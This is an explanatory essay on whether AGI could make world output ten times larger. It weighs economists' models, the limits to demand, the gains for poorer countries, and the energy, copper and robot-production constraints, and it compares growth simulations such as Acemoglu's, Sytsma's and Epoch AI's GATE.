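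Sam Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that human wants have a limit, because our senses can take in only so much and a day has only 24 hours. The television host Jay Leno owns more cars than he can drive, so Hammond regards them as closer to savings than to consumption. In rich countries, extra spending increasingly goes toward competing for status, which Hammond thinks could keep GDP rising without making people much better off.

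There may well be such a limit, but the tenfold claim depends on how far away it is. Many people lack a safe home or a doctor, and even Americans on average incomes still want more. After adjusting for price differences between countries, a tenfold rise would require the average person to find a use for nearly three times what the average American has now. People who already live on that much don't seem to have stopped spending, and some, like Leno with his garage, consume far more.

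In *What will be scarce?*, Imas cites a survey in which the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much in 2022 as the poorest fifth. The gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Richer households tend to have more people, so the gap per person is smaller, but spending shows no sign of levelling off.

People do reach a limit with particular goods, though artificial light may be a poor example. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, borrows it from the economist Luis Garicano to illustrate satiation. The real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and people did not start using 40,000 times as much. A reader's comment under the essay puts the increase at about 13,000 times per person. If that is roughly right, people spend less on light than they used to but use far more than ten times as much.

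New goods also give people new things to want. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who expect people to have enough horses, cheese and yurts one day. They could not have known about cars and smartphones. Trammell writes the benefit people get from goods as

u = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)),

where K is the quantity of goods and N is higher when more kinds of goods exist. If N stays at 1, doubling K from 5 to 10 raises the benefit by less than 1 per cent. If N doubles too, the benefit doubles.

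A tenfold rise in output would therefore need new products as well as more of the old ones, but AGI could help invent the new ones. Cunningham says Hammond's points about limited wants did not seem relevant to the effects of AGI. Cunningham is probably right about a tenfold rise, though Hammond's points would be harder to dismiss for a thousandfold rise.

### Would people pay extra for a human?

Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a person to do the work. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers as well as artists. As machines make other goods cheap, people have more money left for these services, which stay scarce because the number of people does not grow as fast as the number of machines.

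Imas says Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. People valued a print by a human artist 44 per cent more if it was the only copy, but a print by AI only 21 per cent more. Art prints are very different from nursing, though, and the preference for human work might fade among people who grew up with capable machines.

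The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* gives the example of waiters. Restaurants have been able to automate ordering for over a decade, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and government statisticians expect their number to fall by only 1 per cent in the next ten years. But waiters also carry plates, which ordering tablets can't do, so the example may show only that restaurants have automated a small part of the job.

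Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call this kind of work "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They say such jobs will last only if customers can tell people from machines, which may be difficult if a robot priest makes small mistakes on purpose. Customers must also still prefer people when machines do the work better, and have enough income to pay for human work.

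Even a mild preference for people could change spending a great deal. Trammell's Forethought essay gives an example in which a person's well-being is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. Machines can add up to ten units of well-being and human services at most one. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much buyers value one more unit. When K is 1, people spend 9 per cent of their income on human services. When K is 10, they spend 99 per cent, because another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to them.

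Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the example leaves out new kinds of machine-made goods. Original Coca-Cola fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as companies brought out other drinks, and he thinks the share of spending on human services will fall in the same way. Human services also take time. Someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up the machine-made goods they could have enjoyed instead, and as those get better, the concert becomes less attractive. Some rich people may also never have enough of what machines provide, because they want longer lives, more influence or more wealth than their rivals.

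History mostly supports Trammell. The arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of US GDP, and Cunningham notes that people have spent 200 years replacing local musicians and furniture-makers with recordings and furniture from catalogues. Imas replies that machine-made goods won because most households could not afford anything else. He also thinks education, care, hospitality and similar services, which employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, are a better comparison than performers.

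But most of those jobs exist because machines can't yet do them, so their number doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a person once machines could do the work. In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said economists have not collected the data needed to find out. Until they do, Trammell's view seems safer for the long run, although care and teaching may keep many people employed for decades.

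The preference matters more for wages than for the tenfold claim. As Cunningham says, it would not stop the output of everything else from growing. It could still limit total output, as a law reserving work for people would. The 50 million jobs are about 29 per cent of US employment. Suppose customers insisted on a person for all of that work, and machines supplied everything else without limit. In the earlier illustration with equally important tasks, output would then rise about sixfold with an elasticity of 0.3 and twelvefold with 0.5. If customers insisted on a person for only half of that work, output could rise fifteenfold even with an elasticity of 0.3.

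### Who would buy the output if wages collapsed?

Full automation could also take away the wages people would have spent. To see whether output might then shrink, Imas starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using nets and ladders owned by ten people. Each owner is satisfied with ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When automatic nets replace the workers who fish, those workers move to the coconut groves and output rises. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The machines could supply 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200 in total.

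Imas then puts numbers on the argument. Workers spend 90p of each extra pound they receive, and owners spend 20p. If workers get 60 per cent of income, people on average spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62p of each extra pound. There is also baseline spending of 38, which doesn't depend on income. Firms produce only what people buy, so output Y is

Y = 38 + 0.62 × Y, which gives Y = 38/0.38 = 100.

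Now AGI cuts the workers' share of income to 5 per cent, and people spend, on average, only 23.5p of each extra pound of income. Prices drop by 30 per cent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more.

If taxes and transfers gave workers their 60 per cent back, output in this example would still reach only 105. The assumption that lower prices hardly increase what people want to buy rules out a tenfold rise here, no matter who has the money. With workers on 5 per cent of income, baseline spending would have to rise about twentyfold for output to rise tenfold.

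This version also leaves out what happens to the money that owners save. The standard reply is that interest rates fall until firms borrow these savings to build more machines. Korinek and Juelfs add that machines could produce mainly for other machines, with data centers replacing farms. People without wages could also buy things with income from shares, land or government payments.

Imas therefore adds investment, which starts at 15 per cent of output. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, investment would have to exceed 50 per cent of output, which he thinks is unrealistic without many more profitable projects. If interest rates can't fall far enough, weak sales discourage investment, which weakens sales further, and output falls to about 37.

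Households in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation invest more than half of their income because new capital earns such high returns. In Imas's model, by contrast, no one would buy what a new machine produced. Hammond warns that if owners only reinvested, the result would resemble China's empty new cities. But owners who wanted medical research, space travel or better homes would have plenty to invest in, at least until output had grown tenfold.

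Output would shrink permanently only if machines took over nearly all work, owners wanted nothing more and found nothing worth investing in, and governments did nothing as most voters lost their incomes. Imas considers this combination very unlikely. He told Patel that when Trammell called the conditions implausible, he replied that this was the point of the essay. A temporary fall is easier to imagine, since people could lose their wages faster than firms could develop new products or governments could set up new benefits.

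Too little saving could also reduce output. Imas describes an earlier model, *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In it, young people save part of their wages for old age, and these savings pay for the economy's capital. When software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers, wages eventually fall and young people save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent and later falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to respond.

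The remedy for a shortage of buyers is to give money to people who will spend it, but a shortage of savings requires giving it to people who will invest it. Imas favours a public fund that owns shares and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does, because it could help with both shortages.

### Would the gains reach poorer countries?

Russell's goal is a comfortable income for everyone, but a tenfold rise in world GDP would not guarantee that. World GDP would still reach $1,280 trillion if US output grew 36-fold and other countries' output stayed the same, which would leave about 96 per cent of the world's people no richer.

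*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), a paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models 17 regions that contain 99 per cent of the world's population. In its main scenario, workers' share of US income falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share rises from about 34 per cent to 60 per cent by 2060, which is still far short of full automation. This raises US GDP in 2050 by 71 per cent according to the paper's summary, or 75 per cent according to its main text, but barely changes world GDP.

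Firms gain most from automation where wages are high and capital is cheap, so the United States adopts it first and draws investment away from other countries. People also save less because they expect to be richer later. Interest rates rise, and countries with cheap labour grow more slowly. China does not adopt the newest technology until 2046.

The result depends on capital staying scarce for decades. If machines could quickly build more machines, the shortage would end sooner. Benzell and Ye expect very fast world growth in the long run if capital's share of income reaches 90 per cent or more. Before then, they say, Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa could lose so much investment that their governments could not afford planned welfare payments.

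The simulation classes the lowest-earning 76 per cent of US workers as low-skill. Their average annual pay rises by only $10,000 between 2022 and 2060, while pay for the top 4 per cent rises by $350,000. Even so, a low-skill person born in 2020 is 49 per cent better off than they would be without the faster automation. But if the technology mainly helps highly skilled workers, the low-skill group's share of national income falls from 22 to 4 per cent, and everyone in the group born before 2060 is worse off.

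Benzell and Ye also test a basic income of $5,000 a year. If a progressive income tax or a consumption tax pays for it, low-skill workers are considerably better off and GDP is only about 2 to 3 per cent lower by 2050. If the United States alone raises corporate taxes to pay for it, companies move abroad and every group is worse off. A scheme to help young workers save, which is closer to Imas's remedy, lowers GDP by 5 per cent by 2100, largely because of the taxes and transfers it requires.

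An American basic income would not help people in Nigeria. Trammell told Patel that poorer countries should try to own part of the gains from AI, perhaps by setting up national funds to buy shares or by subsidizing citizens who buy them. If machine-made goods became very cheap, even small savings could buy a lot. But the poorest countries have the least to invest, and they would have to pick the right companies.

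Imas suggested in the same conversation that companies everywhere might use AI the way they use electricity, if freely available models stay only months behind the best ones. He also described a worse possibility where rich countries automate the production of goods they now import. Poorer countries would then lose export income before they had the machines to replace it.

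## Would land, energy and materials set a ceiling?

Some poorer countries own resources that an automated economy would need but could not manufacture, such as desert land and copper ore. The full-automation model Y = AK + BL leaves these resources out. Its growth comes only from inputs that can multiply, such as robots that build more robots.

### Adding land to the model

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input, W, which they call land for short:

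Y = A × F(K, L)^a × W^(1−a).

F combines machines and workers, which can now replace each other, and A is again total factor productivity. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to everything except land. In this version land always earns the same share, because its elasticity of substitution with the other inputs is exactly one.

In the long run capital grows as fast as output. If technology improves at a rate g_A, output grows at g_Y = g_A + a × g_Y, which gives

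g_Y = g_A / (1 − a).

Today only capital can accumulate, and it earns about a third of income, so a is about a third and the multiplier on g_A is 1.5. If machines can do all work and land earns 5 per cent of income, a is 0.95 and the multiplier is 20. With technology improving by 1 per cent a year, the economy would then grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 1.5 per cent.

Growth may take a long time to reach that rate. The bakery economy from the Solow example needs £3 of capital for £1 of output. With full automation and the same 1 per cent improvement in technology, it would grow tenfold in about 41 years, or 38 without the land constraint. If it needed £1 of capital for £1 of output instead, growth would be 20 per cent from the start.

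Even if technology stopped improving, this kind of land constraint would hardly matter for a tenfold rise. The bakery economy would eventually stop growing, as in Solow's model, but at about 16,000 times its starting output instead of 1.29 times.

If the elasticity of substitution between land and machines is below one, land's share of income rises towards 100 per cent as machines multiply, and output eventually stops growing. An input that takes 5 per cent of income today and can't expand would limit output to 3.6 times its present level with an elasticity of 0.3, and to 20 times with 0.5. A freeze on building permits would have the same effect. With such an input, a tenfold rise in output needs an elasticity above about 0.43, or technology that gets more out of each unit of the input.

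Trammell and Korinek think the economy is unlikely to hit such a hard limit in the foreseeable future. Less than 5 per cent of income goes to the owners of natural resources, and that share is not rising appreciably. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

The income share is the weaker evidence. Suppose resources earn 5 per cent of income today and their supply can't grow. In an economy ten times larger, they would still earn 5 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs were one, but 13 per cent if it were 0.7 and 50 per cent if it were 0.5. With an elasticity below 0.43, the economy could not grow tenfold. Today's share is 5 per cent in every case, so it doesn't show which elasticity is correct. The share's past stability doesn't show this either, because people extracted more resources as output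 grew.

The comparison with sunlight is more useful because it measures how far supply could expand. Even if energy use rose tenfold, it would equal less than one five-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the comparison doesn't measure how long people would need to build the equipment.

### How much energy would it take?

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (EJ) for the first time in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. An economy ten times larger would need about 6,000 EJ a year if it used as much energy per unit of output as today's does.

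A world economy ten times larger would probably need less than ten times as much energy, because energy use grows more slowly than output. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* that energy demand rose by 1.3 per cent in 2025. The world economy grew by a little over 3 per cent, so energy per unit of output fell by about 2 per cent. Faster growth would leave less time for these reductions to add up.

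Switching to electricity would save more. Fossil fuels supply 86 per cent of the world's energy, but burning them wastes about two-thirds of the energy they contain. Without those losses, about 260 EJ would do the work that 600 EJ does now.

| Assumption about energy use | Energy needed for tenfold output (EJ a year) | Multiple of 2025 supply |
|---|---|---|
| Same energy per unit of output as today | 6,000 | 10 |
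| 2% less per unit each year, tenfold output in 15 years | 4,400 | 7.4 |
| 2% less per unit each year, tenfold output in 50 years | 2,200 | 3.6 |
| No combustion losses, no other savings | 2,600 | 4.3 |

The last row is about 710,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Solar panels produced about 2,800 TWh in 2025, 600 TWh more than the year before, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). No source of electricity had ever grown by so much in a year, except in recoveries after global shocks. If it kept adding 600 TWh a year, solar power would take nearly 1,200 years to supply an economy ten times larger.

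China installed 368 of the 605 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels added worldwide in 2025 (pv magazine USA, *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025*, 2026). Even if every country installed as many per person as China, a tenfold rise would take more than 300 years, so to achieve it within a few decades, the pace of installation would have to increase year after year.

Solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, and eight more doublings at that pace would reach 710,000 TWh in about 24 years. Reaching it in 15 years would take growth of 45 per cent a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts slower growth than either, with solar output rising by another 600 TWh in 2026 and by a similar amount in 2027. That forecast doesn't assume anything like AGI, but it shows how far current growth is from what a tenfold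 economy would need.

The energy needed to make solar panels also limits how fast solar power can expand. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to build and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to build it, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can supply the energy to build more. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that today's solar power system takes 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build it, counting everything that goes into it. The system could still double in a little over a year, so this limit wouldn't prevent a tenfold rise in 15 years.

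Land is not a serious obstacle either. If the new panels perform like those already installed and are rated at 200 watts per square metre, they would cover about 3.6 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of India. Solar farms would take up more land than this because they also need gaps between the rows.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what could follow once AI can do research, estimates that collecting sunlight over less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts would be enough for a hundredfold increase in energy use. This is too optimistic for existing technology because it counts nearly all the sunlight as usable energy. Today's panels on 2 per cent of the oceans would yield about 5,200 EJ of electricity a year, which is about nine times present energy supply and twice the 2,600 EJ in the table.

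The supply of sunlight would eventually limit exponential growth. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) warn that AI could raise growth in electricity demand from 3 per cent a year to 15 per cent, and that growth at this rate would exhaust the Earth's energy resources within decades. If all energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would increase tenfold in less than 17 years, but would take about 61 years to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

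### Oil and copper

Oil would run short much sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times larger with today's methods would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. AI Frontiers estimates that an automated economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Even if each doubling took four years, output would grow tenfold in about 13 years.

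Copper is a harder test, because nearly all electrical equipment contains it. Part 1 draws on the US Geological Survey and other sources for these figures:

- Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year.
- Reserves, the deposits that are worth mining now, hold 980 million tonnes.
- All resources, including deposits that nobody has found yet, hold perhaps 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. Ten times as much equipment of the same kind would take another 7.2 billion tonnes, more than geologists expect all deposits to hold. Recycling would help little while the economy was growing, because the copper already mined would still be in existing buildings and machines.

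The copper ore that miners dig contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Part 1 projects around 0.15 per cent by the time the economy is ten times larger. At that grade, a mine would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as today. The economy could afford that, since all mining is only about 1 per cent of output.

In rock that contains less than roughly 0.1 per cent copper, the metal no longer forms grains of its own. Its atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from grains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to the vast amount of copper in the Earth's crust as a reserve supply, but the crust averages only 0.006 per cent copper, so nearly all of that supply would take this much more energy to extract.

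An economy ten times larger would have to use less copper per unit of output, and substituting aluminium makes this possible. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large as copper-wound ones. Aluminium makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, so the main constraint is the electricity for smelting it.

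Copper also shows that an input's small share of income is a poor guide to whether it could limit growth. At $12,000 a tonne, a year's output from the world's mines is worth about 0.2 per cent of world GDP. If nothing could replace copper, a shortage could still hold back the rest of the economy. It probably won't, because engineers know how to use another metal instead.

Better design could save even more. Solar plants now contain about 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so 710,000 TWh a year would take nearly 4 billion tonnes, four times present reserves. The stripped-down system that Part 4 describes would need only about 70 million tonnes. But it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, would use up today's reserves of iodine and caesium, and would need rebuilding after only a year.

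### Robots that build robots

If the materials are available, the remaining question is how fast machines could use them to expand the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines AGI only by non-physical tasks. Like AI Frontiers, though, it expects the automation of physical work to follow, and it gives some estimates of how fast robots and factories could then multiply.

One example is an automated factory that can build a copy of itself in two years. If three-quarters of such factories build more factories and the rest make other goods, the total number of factories would double about every 2.5 years, and their output would grow tenfold in a little over eight years.

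Another example gives a much faster doubling. A robot that costs $100,000 works nearly round the clock and replaces about five workers who each earn $50,000 a year. After running costs, it earns back its price in less than six months, so reinvesting all its earnings would double the number of robots twice a year. That rate lasts only while robots are scarce, because once they are common, nobody will pay $250,000 a year for work that another robot will do for a fraction of that. The factory example is more believable for an entire economy because it depends on construction times instead of today's wages.

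The paper also mentions fruit flies, whose populations can double their total weight in less than a week. They show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but an economy run by AI would also have to build chip factories to grow.

Robot production is starting from a low base. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That number has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since few of the machines can do much useful work. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, is about 570,000 a year and doubles every eight years.

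Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand soars at the end of 2027. A factory the size of a car plant takes six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes for the joints, and current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

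Even 10 million robots a year is small next to a human workforce of 3.7 billion. If production reached that level in 2030 and then doubled every year, the total built would pass a billion in 2036. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots. These could speed up the later years of growth considerably, but they would help much less in the first few, when people would still have to build the factories.

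### Should the economy grow that much?

O'Neill and colleagues object to explosive growth as a goal. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should aim for well-being within environmental limits instead of higher GDP. They write that humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how much change the climate, fresh water and other natural systems can safely take. They argue that economic activity is tightly tied to energy and materials, so such growth could be catastrophic.

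Some researchers don't expect efficiency to overcome resource limits, because of the rebound effect. When a factory learns to make its product with less energy, the product gets cheaper and people buy more of it, which uses up some or all of the energy saved.

The usual reply is that GDP measures value, so it can grow without a matching rise in the use of materials. A better medicine may take no more material than a worse one, and a film needs no more sets for a billion viewers than for a thousand. Output has grown faster than energy use, as the figures for 2025 show.

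But energy use still rose. For output to grow tenfold in 15 years without using more resources, resource use per unit of output would have to fall by 14 per cent a year, seven times as fast as energy use per unit fell in 2025. The reply also fits badly with the argument for fast growth, which relies on building many more robots, factories and power stations, and these would take a lot of metal and concrete.

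Environmental damage doesn't have to grow as fast as material use, though. A tenfold economy that ran on sunlight could emit less carbon than today's. O'Neill and colleagues accept that renewable power is cheaper than fossil fuels, and say the obstacles to using it are social and political. They doubt that better technology will be enough, and the record amount of coal the world burned in 2025 supports that doubt.

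One proposal is to cap the use of energy and materials by law. A cap would fix the supply of energy, and if energy takes 5 per cent of spending, the limits worked out for land would apply to it too. Replacing all fossil fuels with electricity would get about 2.3 times as much work out of the same energy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, that would raise the limit from 3.6 times present output to a little over eight times.

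## What do simulations give for the coming decades?

Limited energy, a shortage of people for the jobs AI hasn't taken over and the time it takes to build machines could all slow growth at once. Simulations combine several such forces to calculate growth over a period of years. Their results differ enormously, largely because they make different assumptions about what AI can do. To test whether AGI would make the economy ten times larger, a simulation has to let AI do every task, not just part of the office work.

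### Adding up small savings

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives one of the lowest estimates. Acemoglu uses a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, under which a small saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of costs. If bookkeeping makes up 5 per cent of a bakery's costs and AI makes it 14 per cent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 0.7 per cent.

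Acemoglu's numbers for the United States are close to the bakery's. He estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work, and that within ten years firms would find it worth using for 23 per cent of that, or 4.6 per cent of all work. For that work, AI would cut labour costs by 27 per cent, which would reduce total costs by about 14 per cent. Total factor productivity (TFP) would therefore rise by about 0.7 per cent over ten years, less than it usually rises in one year.

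Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024). Their highest estimate assumes that AI affects 68 per cent of tasks, that firms profit from using it for 80 per cent of those, and that it saves 40 per cent of labour costs. With a labour share of 57 per cent, the gain over ten years is

0.68 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 12.4 per cent.

Their median estimate is 6.8 per cent, ten times Acemoglu's. The formula is so simple that the whole disagreement is about its inputs. The evidence for those inputs comes from early trials of AI that has since improved a great deal.

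The formula can't test the tenfold claim because it rests on Hulten's theorem, which is about small changes. Even if AI did all human work for free, the formula would give a gain of 57 per cent, because it leaves out the machines that people would go on to build.

### Office work without robots

Korinek and colleagues start from the same multiplication but solve their model exactly, so it can handle bigger changes. They also let the capital stock grow as AI makes capital more profitable. Their three scenarios for the United States differ in how much work AI can affect by 2030, how often people use AI for that work, and how much it helps when they do.

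| Scenario | Tasks AI can affect | How often people use it for them | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | +32.4% | 15.4% |

In the modest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7 per cent by 2030, a gain Acemoglu expects to take a decade. In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13 per cent and GDP by 32 per cent. Much of the difference between those two figures comes from a capital stock that is 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI.

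Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. In the extreme scenario, pay in office and professional jobs falls 11.5 per cent below its path without AI. Pay in all other jobs rises 34 per cent above its own path without AI, because physical work becomes scarce when robotics doesn't advance rapidly.

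Growth of 15.4 per cent a year would produce a tenfold rise in 15 years if it lasted, but AI that does only cognitive work could not sustain it. About 38 per cent of labour in the model is in occupations that AI doesn't affect. If AI did all the other work at no cost, every displaced worker moved into those occupations, and capital remained available at today's return, then by the model's formulas GDP would be 1/0.376², or about seven times what it would have been without AI. If the displaced workers stayed idle, the multiple would be only 2.7. Going from a sevenfold to a tenfold increase would take another 17 years of ordinary growth at 2 per cent a year.

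### AI agents that can replace every worker

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a model to compare two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", an AI agent can do any job, including a researcher's, and does the work of one to ten people.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain numbers. Growth averages 1.8 per cent a year without AI, 2.0 per cent in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World. Growth is thus 3.8 percentage points higher on average with agents than with tools, but the median difference is 2.6 points, because a few runs with very high growth raise the average.

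At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6 per cent, the economy is two and a half times its starting size after 20 years. Although machines can replace everyone in the model, the supply of computers limits growth. Society spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP a year on compute, and the price of compute falls by 15 per cent a year, which makes it 26 times cheaper after 20 years. If the price halved every two years, as Hanson assumed in 1998, compute would become about 1,000 times cheaper over the same period.

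The most important number is how many agents a given amount of compute can run. Sytsma calls his values for it "highly speculative", and they span a factor of 1,000. The averages therefore depend on where he set the limits of these ranges and aren't forecasts.

Other assumptions favour fast growth. The agents are safe, nobody resists them politically, and ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Korinek and colleagues assume. Growth also accelerates. In runs where agents make up at least 90 per cent of researchers, growth by 2045 is more than 15 percentage points above Tool World's, though Sytsma puts the gap at 25 points or more in the list of key findings. In such runs a tenfold rise would come much sooner than the 20-year average suggests.

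### Investing a quarter of world output in AI

The research group Epoch AI gets far higher growth from a model of the world economy that also ends in full automation. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment pays for compute and better AI software, the compute automates tasks, and the resulting richer economy has more to invest in AI. The model includes bottlenecks between tasks and limits on energy.

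*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. These results surprised Potlogea and Ho because the tasks in their model are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

The earlier illustration with equally important tasks helps to explain the result. If the elasticity is 0.6 and all displaced workers move to other tasks, free output from 30 per cent of tasks makes the economy about two and a half times larger. Growth averages 20 per cent a year if this takes five years, but 3 per cent if it takes 30. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as the share of tasks automated, and automation is very fast in GATE.

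Growth in the simulation is fast because the best policy in the model was to spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. They argue that such spending could make sense because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI after full automation. But nobody invested on that scale, so the dates in the simulation have little value. The default run shows growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

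The model can also include three obstacles to growth. AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 per cent a year when 40 per cent of tasks are automated, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The first two obstacles cut initial investment only from 24 to 15 per cent of world output, so the model still leaves out most of what holds back real investors.

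Potlogea and Ho report criticism from both sides. Sceptics object that the model ignores robotics and market power, and that it assumes businesses automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Some AI researchers think the model is too cautious, because in it AI can't rapidly improve itself without more hardware and TFP in the rest of the economy never grows. The objection about adoption seems the most serious for the next 15 years, since the model's high growth depends on fast adoption.

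The table below extends each model's growth rate until output is ten times larger, a calculation that is not part of any of the models. For Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel, the growth rate is the yearly productivity gain plus ordinary US growth of 2 per cent.

| Model | Horizon | Can AI do every task? | Growth per year | Years to tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | No | 2.07% | 112 |
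| Aghion and Bunel, median | 10 years | No | 2.7% | 87 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | To 2030 | No, cognitive work only | 2.4% | 96 |
| The same, substantial | To 2030 | No, cognitive work only | 5.4% | 43 |
| The same, extreme | To 2030 | No, cognitive work only | 15.4% | 15 |
| Sytsma, Tool World | 2025–2045 | No | 2.0% | 116 |
| Sytsma, Agent World | 2025–2045 | Yes | 4.6% (median), 5.8% (mean) | 51, 41 |
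| *GATE*, 30% of tasks automated | Until full automation | Yes, eventually | Over 20% | Under 13 |
| *GATE* with brakes, 40% automated | Until full automation | Yes, eventually | 12% | 20 |

Sytsma's model and GATE both allow full automation, but one takes three or four times as long as the other to reach a tenfold rise. The main reason seems to be that people build different amounts of compute in the two models. Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent growth after full automation also depends on very high investment. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people keep doing some tasks for decades, and the economy becomes ten times larger between shortly before 2050 and early next century.

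### Five things that would all have to go right

Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5 per cent a year as a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 per cent. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
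3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

A list like this can make a conclusion look stronger than it is. If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it would be about 8 per cent. The conditions aren't independent, though. If AI automated research quickly, for example, automation elsewhere would probably speed up too.

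Not all five conditions are necessary. In the simplest model of full automation, the economy can grow by 20 per cent a year without better technology if machines can build more machines fast enough. The fourth condition is also less demanding than it sounds. At 15 per cent growth, an attack that destroyed 5 per cent of a year's output would set the economy back by about four months. Cyber incidents would reduce growth to 10 per cent only if they took an additional 4 per cent of output every year or deterred firms from using AI.

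The third condition has more support. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, warns that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, leaving a smaller consumer market to make AI innovation profitable. In Korinek and Suh's model, households raise their saving from 21.5 to 56 per cent of income. If they did so overnight, consumer spending would fall by 44 per cent. With output growing at 18 per cent a year, spending would recover in about three and a half years and then keep rising. The danger is that firms would stop investing during those years and prevent the recovery.

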